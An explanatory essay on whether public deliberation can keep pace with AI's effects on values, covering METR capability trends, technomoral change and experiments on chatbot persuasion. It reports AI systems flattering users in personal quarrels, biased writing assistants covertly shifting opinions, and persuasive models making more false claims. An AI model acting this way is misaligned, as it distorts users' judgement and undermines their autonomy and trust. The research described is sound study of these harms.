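# How AI affects human values, and whether public deliberation can keep pace

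## What it means for technology to outpace deliberation

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks people once thought only human minds could do, such as writing, translating and programming. Most of the AI systems that have drawn public attention since late 2022 run on large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text and are then trained further to answer questions and carry out work. People use them for schoolwork, medical questions, legal letters and companionship. Firms and governments use them too, including in war. Developers release new versions every few months, while a parliament usually needs years to pass a law and a court may need years to settle a case.

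Many philosophers, lawyers and politicians worry about the difference between those speeds. They worry that AI will do damage before anyone regulates it. A less obvious worry is that by the time a society asks whether it wants a certain use of AI, people's habits, their expectations and the standards by which they would have judged it may already have shifted. Other researchers think the danger is smaller than it looks, because a new capability changes little until people and organisations adapt to it, which they do slowly.

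### Values, institutions and deliberation

A value here is something people consider worth protecting and use to judge conduct. Five come up often in arguments over AI. Autonomy is the ability to make decisions for one's own reasons, which a persuasive machine might weaken. Honesty means not lying, and also that a text, face or voice is what it appears to be. Privacy is control over who learns what about oneself. Human responsibility for grave decisions means that a person whom others can question and blame decides whether to fire a weapon or send someone to prison. The worth of one's own work is the sense that doing something well matters even if a machine could do it more cheaply.

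The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is a whole teaching document on what AI puts at stake. Its declared subject, "safeguarding the human person", is wider than any single right or harm. This suggests how the five values are connected, because each concerns something a person does in his or her own name, whether deciding, telling the truth, confiding, answering for an act or making something. Leo signed the letter on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers. Leo XIII wrote about a century after mechanised factories spread through Britain, while Leo XIV wrote three and a half years after the launch of ChatGPT. Even a very old institution can therefore take a position quickly, though doing so is much easier than changing what employers or armies do.

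Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, define institutions as "the established ways we organize knowledge, work, and governance". By that definition, peer review, clinical trials, school exams and juries are institutions, as well as churches and parliaments.

In public deliberation, people affected by a decision hear evidence and arguments, weigh them together and reach a judgement that can bind or guide those in power. One form is the citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lot to mirror the population. An opinion poll is not deliberation, because respondents answer on the spot without hearing anyone else's reasons. Deliberation can only be shortened so far, because organisers must find participants and experts, and a large part of its purpose is to give participants time to change their minds.

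### How a technology changes values

Technomoral change is a change in moral beliefs, practices or concepts that a technology brings about. The mechanical ventilator is one example. Until the middle of the twentieth century, doctors and families generally took a person to be dead when heartbeat and breathing stopped. Ventilators then kept air and blood moving in patients whose brains had permanently ceased to work, so the old test could no longer clearly establish whether a patient was dead. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed a new criterion based on the brain. Kansas wrote one into law in 1970, and other American states followed over the next two decades. This revision of the concept of death changed what doctors owe a patient and when surgeons may remove organs for transplant, though the engineers who built ventilators had not set out to cause it.

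Nothing in this story shows that the newer concept is worse. Many people think it is better, and transplant patients are alive because of it, though some religious communities and philosophers still reject it. Claiming that a technology changed a value for the worse requires an argument beyond evidence of the change, and writers on AI sometimes leave that argument out.

The Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra, who did much to establish the subject, stresses that most morality consists of routines that people notice only when something new disturbs them. In a 2023 taxonomy, John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra list the ways technology can do this. It can add an option or make an existing one easier to choose. The ventilator, for example, added an option that required families to decide when to stop treatment, which earlier families never had to do. Technology can also create new relationships,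 shift the burdens and balance of power within old ones, or change the information and metaphors through which people see a situation.

Values can start to change before a product is widely used. In a 2019 paper, Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek studied YouTube comments on videos about Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera. The commenters were working out what privacy meant around such a device, and the device they were judging partly shaped their ideas of privacy.

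Inside organisations, norms can change without anyone debating them. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, describes how this could happen with drone swarms in disaster response. A designer decides which alerts an operator's screen shows first. Operators get used to working in that order, and managers write it into training and procedures. Eventually the organisation treats it as the way the work should be done and assigns responsibility accordingly. Longo bases this account on a review of other scholars' work and did not follow an actual organisation through these stages, so it is best read as a plausible mechanism. If it is right, a norm can become established without anyone ever choosing it.

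### Cultural lag, the pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The American sociologist William Ogburn named the oldest of these worries "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922). Cultural lag is the delay between a change in material culture, his term for tools and machines, and the adjustment of the laws, customs and beliefs that have to fit it. One of his examples was industrial accidents. Powered machinery injured American workers in large numbers in the later nineteenth century, but courts kept applying liability rules suited to small workshops, and states only began replacing those rules with compensation schemes around 1910.

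In Ogburn's account, technology leads and society has to catch up. A weakness of this view is that it makes a community that examines a technology and declines to adapt to it look merely late. It also largely leaves out how far the technology may itself have altered the values that are supposed to catch up.

Legal scholars such as Gary Marchant have developed a narrower claim, known as the pacing problem, that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it. Some lawyers reply that good law need not keep up with technology at all. Slow lawmaking is also not a serious fault if legislators can repair the damage afterwards, so the pacing problem matters only where people suffer serious harm in the meantime or where the delay makes the damage much harder to repair.

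In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why technology might outpace deliberation. A technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are still unknown. By the time they are known, it is hard to change because companies have invested in it, people have learned skills around it and other products depend on it. This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma, and it means that acting early and waiting both carry risks. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, applies it to systems that produce text and images. Developers are building these systems into search engines and communication platforms, so they may become entrenched before anyone has examined them properly. Klenk adds that the systems keep changing while ethicists assess them, so a well-supported claim about one model may be false of the next.

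Technomoral change complicates the dilemma further. Collingridge assumed that people who learned the effects of a technology late would at least recognise the bad ones. If the technology has meanwhile changed their standards, they may see nothing wrong with the same effects. They might be right, having learned something, or they might simply have got used to the effects, and it is hard for them to tell which. The extreme case is value lock-in, where one set of values becomes so entrenched that later generations can hardly revise it.

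### Capability, adoption and social effect

The claim that AI outpaces deliberation compares two speeds, but the speed of AI can refer to at least three things. Capability is what a system can do in a test. Adoption is how many people use it, and how much. Social effect is how people's lives, work and institutions change as a result. People who argue about pace often draw conclusions about social effect from figures for capability.

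The best-known measure of capability comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long each takes a human expert. It then runs a model on all of them and plots the model's success rate against the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the length, in human time, of the tasks it completes half the time. METR keeps a running record of the results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time.

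The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 in the original data (METR, 2026). Growth has been faster lately, and METR's January 2026 revision put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, a little over four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an account from MIT Technology Review, gives four months for the whole original plot. That figure fits only the later part of the plot, but it is reasonable for the current pace. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the exponential growth continued on some capabilities.

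If a capability doubles every *d* months and a law takes *L* months to make, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) in that time. If the law takes 24 months, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(24/7), or about 11, at the older pace of one doubling every 7 months, and by 2^(24/4), or 64, at the recent pace of one every 4 months.

| Length of the process | Growth if *d* = 7 months | Growth if *d* = 4 months |
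|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 64 times |
| 36 months | 35 times | 512 times |

Suppose a law's drafters have in mind a model that can handle a 12-hour task. Two years later, at the recent pace, they would face one that can handle a 768-hour task, or 19 working weeks. A process must finish within one doubling time if capability is to do no more than double before it ends. At the recent pace that is four months, so even a six-month citizens' assembly, which is quick by the standards of such assemblies, would take too long.

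Because *d* is in the exponent, small errors in it have a large effect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. That is reassuring about the trend, but a 10% error in *d* could still change the factor of 64 to anything from 44 to 102. Estimates of individual models' horizons are less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that the best model's horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12 in two and a half months, which would mean doubling every two months. However, the 95% confidence interval on the 12 hours ran from 5.3 to 66, so the data are also consistent with almost no progress. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to a shortage of very long tasks, many of which have only a guessed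 human completion time.

Even a perfect estimate of task length would not measure social effect. A factor of 64 in task length does not mean that a model is 64 times as able. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A 50% success rate is also far below what a hospital or a court would accept. Test tasks are also tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections of the METR trend with internal figures from two AI companies on the tasks their staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

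AI systems that can complete longer tasks are not necessarily more harmful. A chatbot can flatter a lonely user in a few seconds. If a hundred million people consult it about their marriages, it may affect people's values more than a model that can work alone for a month but serves a few thousand engineers.

OpenAI counted 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025, less than three years after its launch, and Klenk cites research finding that generative AI spread faster than personal computers or the commercial internet did. But user counts don't show how much people use it, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it seldom, so it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours and raised labour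 productivity by less than one percentage point. Those figures are more than two years old and models have improved greatly since, but they show that a technology can be widely adopted while its effect on society is small.

A striking recent estimate of AI's effect on actual work concerns AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) discusses how METR estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

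### Whether organisations set the pace

Kapoor and colleagues argue that the speed at which AI capabilities improve is a poor guide to the speed of social change. They call AI transformative and expect models to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of human and organisational change limits how fast society is transformed. In their example from medicine, even if AI finds promising drugs in days, patients still wait years for clinical trials, because regulators require them and unsafe drugs kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in the Knight essay that where safety is at stake, the use of AI trails its invention by decades. That essay describes a widely sold tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in the developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

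Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to making preservation of the status quo the goal. As an example, they cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. They want institutions to reform, for instance by finding out whether some drug testing could run on computers.

Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, all now forecast that AI will probably outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. AI would then speed up its own improvement, and *d* would shrink. If *d* fell from four months to two, growth over the 24 months a law takes would be 4,096-fold instead of 64-fold.

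These views lead to different predictions, some of which people can already check. If the mismatch is real and growing, the tasks that companies give AI should lengthen until they approach the projections. Legislators should find their rules describe products nobody sells any more, and uses of AI should become hard to undo before any public body has examined them. Surveys taken before and after people adopt a product should show them accepting things they used to reject, without having heard an argument for the change. If organisations set the pace, AI's test scores should keep rising while productivity, death rates and court backlogs change gradually, and the gap between AI's performance on tests and in real work should stay wide. The most heavily regulated fields should change last.

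So far the evidence on work tends to support Kapoor and colleagues. Naam found that the gap between projections and actual use was growing. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models did worse on tasks requiring judgement than on coding. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor and colleagues gave expert reviewers research papers produced by AI agents, and the reviewers rejected them. The acceleration at Anthropic is evidence against their view, but Anthropic is only one company, in the industry best placed to use the technology.

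This argument is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. Legislatures and courts are organisations too, so whatever slows a hospital's use of AI may also slow the government's response, and the outcome depends on which is slower. The argument also applies best where people use AI through an organisation. A hospital takes years to buy and test a system, but a teenager can start confiding in a chatbot immediately, without a committee's approval. Adoption alone may change values that depend mainly on private habit, as autonomy and privacy largely do.

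## Chatbots and writing assistants that change people's judgements

To test whether a chatbot changes people's minds, researchers randomly assign them to use an AI system or go without, or to use versions with different instructions, and then compare their answers. Counting users cannot show this. Random assignment is needed because someone who becomes more certain about leaving a partner after asking a chatbot may have been growing more certain anyway. Since 2023, several teams have run such experiments on moral questions, from the death penalty to family quarrels. Most instructed the AI to push in a chosen direction, which makes its influence easier to detect but means the results apply most directly to deliberately biased systems.

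### Writing with a biased assistant

Email programs, word processors and phones now offer to finish people's sentences. In an early test of how this affects opinions, doctoral student Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reported that people whose AI assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

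Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this with two more experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total. They published the results in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The team preregistered both experiments, recording its hypotheses and methods in advance, and so could not pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

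*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. Some participants wrote unaided. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. The suggestions came from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that the team had told to favour testing. A third group read the AI's arguments as a list and then wrote without help. Everyone then filled in a survey that mixed a question about testing with unrelated ones, to hide its purpose.

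On a scale from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), people who had written with the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who had written unaided. That is as if nearly half of them had moved one step, for instance from "not sure" to a mild yes. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so learning new arguments explains only part of the shift, and something about writing alongside the suggestions explains the rest.

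For the second experiment, the team asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant this time was GPT-4. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant completed the sentence with the claim that the death penalty should be illegal because the American constitution bans cruel and unusual punishment. Participants who used the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its side, while the opinions of those who wrote unaided did not change.

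About three-quarters of participants called the assistant's suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced them. The team told some participants before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others straight afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, a member of the team, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The researchers had expected the warnings to work because similar ones help people resist misinformation.

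The warnings may have failed partly because a warning teaches people to distrust a claim from someone else, whereas these participants had just made the claim themselves. Williams-Ceci offered Dolan three more specific explanations. People may adjust the opinion they report to fit what they have written, which psychologists call reducing cognitive dissonance. They may work out what they think by looking at their own essay. Or the arguments they have just used may come to mind most easily. The experiments could not separate these explanations, which matters because a shift that depends on fresh memory should fade within days. Opinions moved even among the 30% or so of participants who accepted none of the suggested words, perhaps because they borrowed the ideas anyway, or because reading a suggestion while looking for the next phrase is enough.

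The team measured opinions only in the short term. Naaman told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could flip an election. That would require the changes to last until polling day and affect how people vote, and the experiments tested neither.

### Flattery in personal quarrels

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with users or praise them whether or not they deserve it. It arises partly because developers train chatbots to produce replies that users rate highly, and users tend to rate agreement highly. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of its main models, because the update made the model flatter people too much. OpenAI admitted that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback.

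Earlier researchers had mostly counted how often models agreed with false statements. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured approval of what the user had done, which is harder to check because there is often no agreed right answer. They gave 11 models 3,027 requests for personal advice, more than 6,000 statements describing possibly harmful acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In all 2,000 posts, the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. For the advice requests and the harmful acts, the team used GPT-4o to label the replies and calculated an endorsement rate:

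endorsement rate = replies that explicitly approve ÷ (replies that explicitly approve + replies that explicitly disapprove)

On the advice requests, human answers from Reddit and professional columnists had an endorsement rate of 39%. The models averaged about 86%, which is 47 percentage points higher and more than double the human rate. News reports often understate this gap by saying that AI affirms people "about 50% more" than humans do. The models also found the writer not at fault in 51% of the Reddit disputes and approved of 47% of the harmful acts. One Reddit user had hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable".

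These rates need careful interpretation. The formula leaves out neutral replies, which were the majority. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 advice requests counted, so a model that seldom took sides could still score as highly flattering. When Cheng and colleagues sorted the replies in other ways, the models still approved far more often than people did. The Reddit figure has a different weakness. The team used only posts where the forum had blamed the writer, so every disagreement with the forum counted as flattery, and a model's score would not show whether it was too harsh on innocent writers. The models also differed widely on these posts. Google's Gemini cleared 18% of the writers, while Alibaba's Qwen cleared 79%.

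The team then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves as the writer of a Reddit post and read an AI reply that said they were in the right or in the wrong. In the other, 800 participants recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, make amends or change.

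| Difference between approving and disapproving AI | Imagined dispute | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 points (62% higher) | +1.04 points (25% higher) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.45 points (28% lower) | −0.49 points (10% lower) |

A later version of the work, published in *Science* in March 2026, added a third experiment and brought the total to 2,405 participants. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. One cause may be that the flattering chatbot rarely encouraged users to consider the other person's view, doing so in fewer than one in ten of its messages.

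Participants rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality and said they were more likely to use that chatbot again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that companies have little commercial reason to reduce sycophancy.

The main weakness of the live experiment is that it had no neutral comparison. The researchers told the "non-sycophantic" chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and no participant talked to an impartial chatbot or went without AI. The one-point gap is therefore between people who were told they were right and people who were told they were wrong. Flattery may have caused all of it, or none of it if only the criticism changed people's judgements. The researchers also did not establish who was at fault in the 800 real quarrels, so some of the people who declined to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The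 experiment does show that a chatbot can change how people judge their own conduct within eight exchanges, whichever side it takes.

The studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) use a better comparison, an impartial chatbot that sets out several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. They report harm to how people feel about dealing with other humans, so they do not settle how flattery affects moral judgement.

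Several members of Cheng's team also tested whether labels protect people. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a flattering chatbot. Some saw no label, and the rest saw one of three banners, stating that the chatbot was AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being. The last two banners made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, by between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). No banner significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

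However, part of this result is inconclusive under the team's preregistered rule, which counted a banner as useless only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. On the measure of how much people felt they were in the right, the margins of error for the two stronger banners reached 0.19 and 0.20, so a small benefit remains possible. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the banners did not change how understood people felt. People also tend to believe that a bias affects others more than themselves, so they may assume a general warning is meant for somebody else.

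### When a flattering chatbot narrowed disagreement

If flattery strengthens whatever people already think, two people who lean opposite ways should end up further apart after consulting a chatbot. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this with 1,510 Americans in March 2026. Unlike Cheng's experiments, theirs included people who made their decision without any AI. Each participant faced ten of thirty tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, investing, calculating a tax bill or judging a policy that would raise incomes but also cause inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then had no chat, a chat of about three minutes with a bot meant to resemble ChatGPT, or a chat with a more flattering version.

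The ordinary bot did flatter users, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought people closer together. Without AI, the final choices of people with opposite leanings were 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the chat reduced that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. When Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers and asked them to predict the result, 82% expected the gap to widen.

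The likely explanation is that even a flattering reply contains facts and objections the user had not considered, and that people who know chatbots flatter can allow for it. In tasks with a correct answer, participants who chatted with the ordinary bot were somewhat more accurate. But making the bot more flattering almost eliminated the narrowing. In that version, 77% of the considerations supported the user.

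This is compatible with what Cheng and colleagues found, because they compared approval with condemnation, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot. The stakes also differed, since splitting three dollars with a stranger involves less pride than quarrelling with a sister. Even so, Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other tasks, which gives some reason to think the result applies beyond financial decisions.

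They also found little sign that competition is making chatbots more flattering. They sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, including leading ones from September 2026. Every model raised more points for the user's leaning than against it, but the imbalance had not grown since 2024. Participants in the experiment also liked the extra-flattering bot slightly less than the ordinary one. People may well prefer approval to condemnation, as Cheng's participants did, without wanting more approval than chatbots already give.

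Reducing disagreement still changes people's judgements. In a tax calculation, convergence can mean that people are getting closer to the right answer. How much a person should give a stranger has no right answer, so convergence only means that people who consulted the same chatbot became more alike. People on both sides may have reflected more carefully, or this may be the homogenising of thought that Naaman worries about. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and three-minute chats cannot show how the same influence would affect a whole population over years.

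### Moral ratings two weeks later

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23. A 54th was excluded because of incomplete data. Participants read eight short scenes, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, and rated how immoral the behaviour was from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four rounds, the chatbot discussed the scene and tried to change the rating without saying so. In the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether dogs or cats make better pets. Participants rated each scene again straight afterwards, and 47 of them rated the scenes once more about two weeks later.

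The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. The average ratings below come from the 26 participants who had data in every condition.

| What the chatbot did | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
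| Talked about something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Regression to the mean could produce this apparent persuasion in both directions, even though the control condition stayed steady. Suppose a woman's settled view of a scene is about 6, but her answers vary between 4 and 8 with her mood and attention. If she answers 8 today, her next answer will probably be lower even if nobody argues with her. Ratings that start high therefore tend to fall and ratings that start low tend to rise, and Teng's chatbot pushed people in those same directions.

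The flat control row does not rule this out. If one control rating falls from 8 to 7 and another rises from 2 to 3, their average stays at 5. The team's overall persuasion index has the same weakness, because it counts a fall from 8 to 7 as successful persuasion in the moral rounds but as a negative change in the neutral ones.

Teng and colleagues try to address this problem in their supplement by splitting the control ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below. Immediately after the chats, neither control group had changed significantly. The ratings the chatbot had targeted changed more than the matching controls, with p-values of 0.045 for leniency and 0.008 for strictness. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.) So regression to the mean alone probably does not explain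 the immediate shift, though the leniency result only just meets that threshold.

Even here, another explanation is possible. Discussing the scene gives people a reason to judge it afresh, and fresh judgements drift towards the middle whatever the chatbot argued. People who spent five minutes talking about cats instead can remember the number they gave before and repeat it. A control chatbot that discussed the scene without taking a side would have tested this explanation.

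The claim of a lasting change is weaker. The supplement compares the second rating with the third, taken two weeks later, but omits the most important comparison, between the first and the third. Over those two weeks, control ratings that had started high fell significantly, as regression to the mean predicts, while the ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed roughly the same. Teng and colleagues take this as proof that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the difference the chatbot had made was shrinking.

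The reported effect sizes are also inconsistent. The largest two-week effect is 2.069 standard deviations in the abstract but 2.269 in the results section. The shift towards strictness, calculated in the usual way from the published averages and spreads, is about 0.95 both immediately and after two weeks, which undercuts the claim that it grew stronger. The team also found no significant difference between the second and third ratings. Elsewhere, an effect of 0.181 is reported with a test statistic that implies about 0.49. The supplement describes the "stricter" ratings as falling further over the two weeks, but in the main results they rise from 4.44 to 4.67.

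These errors mean that the effect sizes are unreliable and that nobody has yet shown a lasting change in moral values with this method, though the chatbot may still have had an effect. Participants also rated how severely the wrongdoer deserved punishment, and the chatbot's influence on these ratings, as measured by the overall index, had disappeared after two weeks.

### Political persuasion and the volume of argument

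Much better evidence on how long persuasion lasts comes from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement on one of 707 political issues, talked to one of 19 models told to argue for a set position, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

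The models moved opinion by about 8 points on average when told only to be as persuasive as possible. A chat with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and between 36% and 42% of the chat's effect remained a month later.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving some models personal information about the participants made them less than half a point more persuasive on average, although many people expect AI to persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person's weak points. Prompts built on moral appeals did worse than a plain instruction to persuade. Telling models to supply facts and evidence worked best, raising the effect to 10.6 points. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

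When the models made more claims, they also made more false ones. Across the experiments, 81% of their claims were accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly. One model did not become more persuasive when the researchers explicitly told it to invent facts.

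Public deliberation is supposed to let people change their minds after hearing evidence, so this kind of influence is not bad in itself. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had GPT-4 argue against it with evidence specific to that theory. Belief fell by about 20% on average and had not risen again two months later. A fact-checker who examined a sample of the AI's claims rated nearly all of them true. In both projects, someone other than the participant chose the conclusion the AI argued for. In a real deliberation, participants also hear the other side and have time to check what they hear.

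The effect may not be as large in ordinary life. Hackenburg's participants were paid volunteers who talked with the chatbot for nine minutes on average, and few people may choose to spend that long discussing housing policy with one.

### Biased on purpose or by accident

These experiments suggest that someone who controls what an assistant writes could use it to influence users, even without a leading model. Hackenburg and colleagues trained one model to predict which reply would be most persuasive and used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies from another. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Safeguards at the largest companies would therefore not stop a determined campaign. The autocomplete experiments also show that users may not notice a bias and that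 telling them about it may not help.

We can conclude much less about the assistants most people use. Williams-Ceci points out that language models can produce text with a political slant that nobody intended. But an ordinary assistant's slant is probably weaker than in an experiment, where every suggestion can be made to favour one side, and it may vary by topic. The half-point shift is better evidence of what a strong bias can do than of what to expect in everyday email.

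The direct evidence on ordinary systems is mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a study by Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) in which standard models had no effect on attitudes to four highly polarised political issues, but deliberately flattering or challenging models sometimes did. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews findings that people became more extreme and more certain after talking to flattering models, and rated themselves more intelligent and empathetic. Ordinary chatbots also flatter, as Cheng's measurements and the test of 102 models found. Whether they do harm depends on what people would have done otherwise. A friend who always takes one's side may judge a quarrel no better than a chatbot would, but a friend who knows both people may judge it far better.

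Lawmakers in California and New York have considered requiring labels, a rule that is among the quickest to write. Trials so far suggest that labels would change people's opinion of a chatbot more than they would change its effect on their judgement. Ibrahim and colleagues would rather change the models so that they offer several perspectives or ask questions before expressing approval. That rule is harder to write because someone has to decide how often a chatbot should disagree with its user. As a simpler precaution, Naaman writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI.

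## Whether hurried choices could last for generations

Slow public debate often does limited harm because people can repair the damage later. Some writers on AI argue that this could change, because AI could lock in values and leave later generations living with choices made in a hurry. Their argument has five steps, some much better supported than others.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| AI influences people's moral and political judgements | Experiments on individuals, mostly over short periods |
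| Over time, this influence makes a whole population's values converge or stop changing | Mathematical models, simulations and one suggestive study of chatbot use |
| Technology will soon advance about ten times faster, but human decision-making will not | Extrapolated trends and argument |
| Choices made in that period could become permanent | Argument, with weaker examples from history |
| Humanity should put off irreversible choices until it has thought about them properly | Moral argument |

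Value lock-in is a serious worry whether it would be accidental or deliberate. It could happen gradually if millions of people settled into agreement with assistants that had learned from them. Someone with enough power could also cause it deliberately by using AI to make a set of rules permanent.

### Norms in a population that keeps consulting AI

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled the gradual kind. They work at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Their simulated population has 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant, and three lists of 60 numbers describe each person's situation:

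- *V* is what the person values now.
- *M* is the assistant's picture of what the person values, learned from past behaviour.
- *E* is the set of values that would serve the person best under present conditions, which keep changing.

At each time step, the person's values and the assistant's picture change as follows:

new *V* = *V* + α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*) + *s*(neighbours' average − *V*) + a small random change

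new *M* = *M* + λ(*V* − *M*)

The assistant pulls the person with strength α towards *M*, its picture of their values. Experience pulls them with strength *w* towards the values that fit present conditions, and friends pull them with strength *s* towards the local average. The assistant updates *M* at rate λ. Because *M* is an average of the person's past values, the assistant always pulls them back towards those values.

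When conditions change steadily, people trail behind them. Tomašev and colleagues derive a delay of (1/*w*)(1 + α/λ) steps. With their default settings of *w* = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, the delay is 20 steps if the assistant has no influence (α = 0) and 40 steps if α = 0.1.

They also simulated a sudden shock, such as a crisis that makes old norms unworkable. At step 30 of a 150-step run, they moved *E* by a distance of 1.5, in a space where each value runs from −1 to 1. The group with α = 0.1 recovered quickly. The group with α = 0.5 stayed far from the new conditions and kept using its assistants heavily. In the model, people judge an assistant by how well it matches them, so they keep trusting one that is out of date in the same way they are. Flattery would make this worse by hiding any mismatch.

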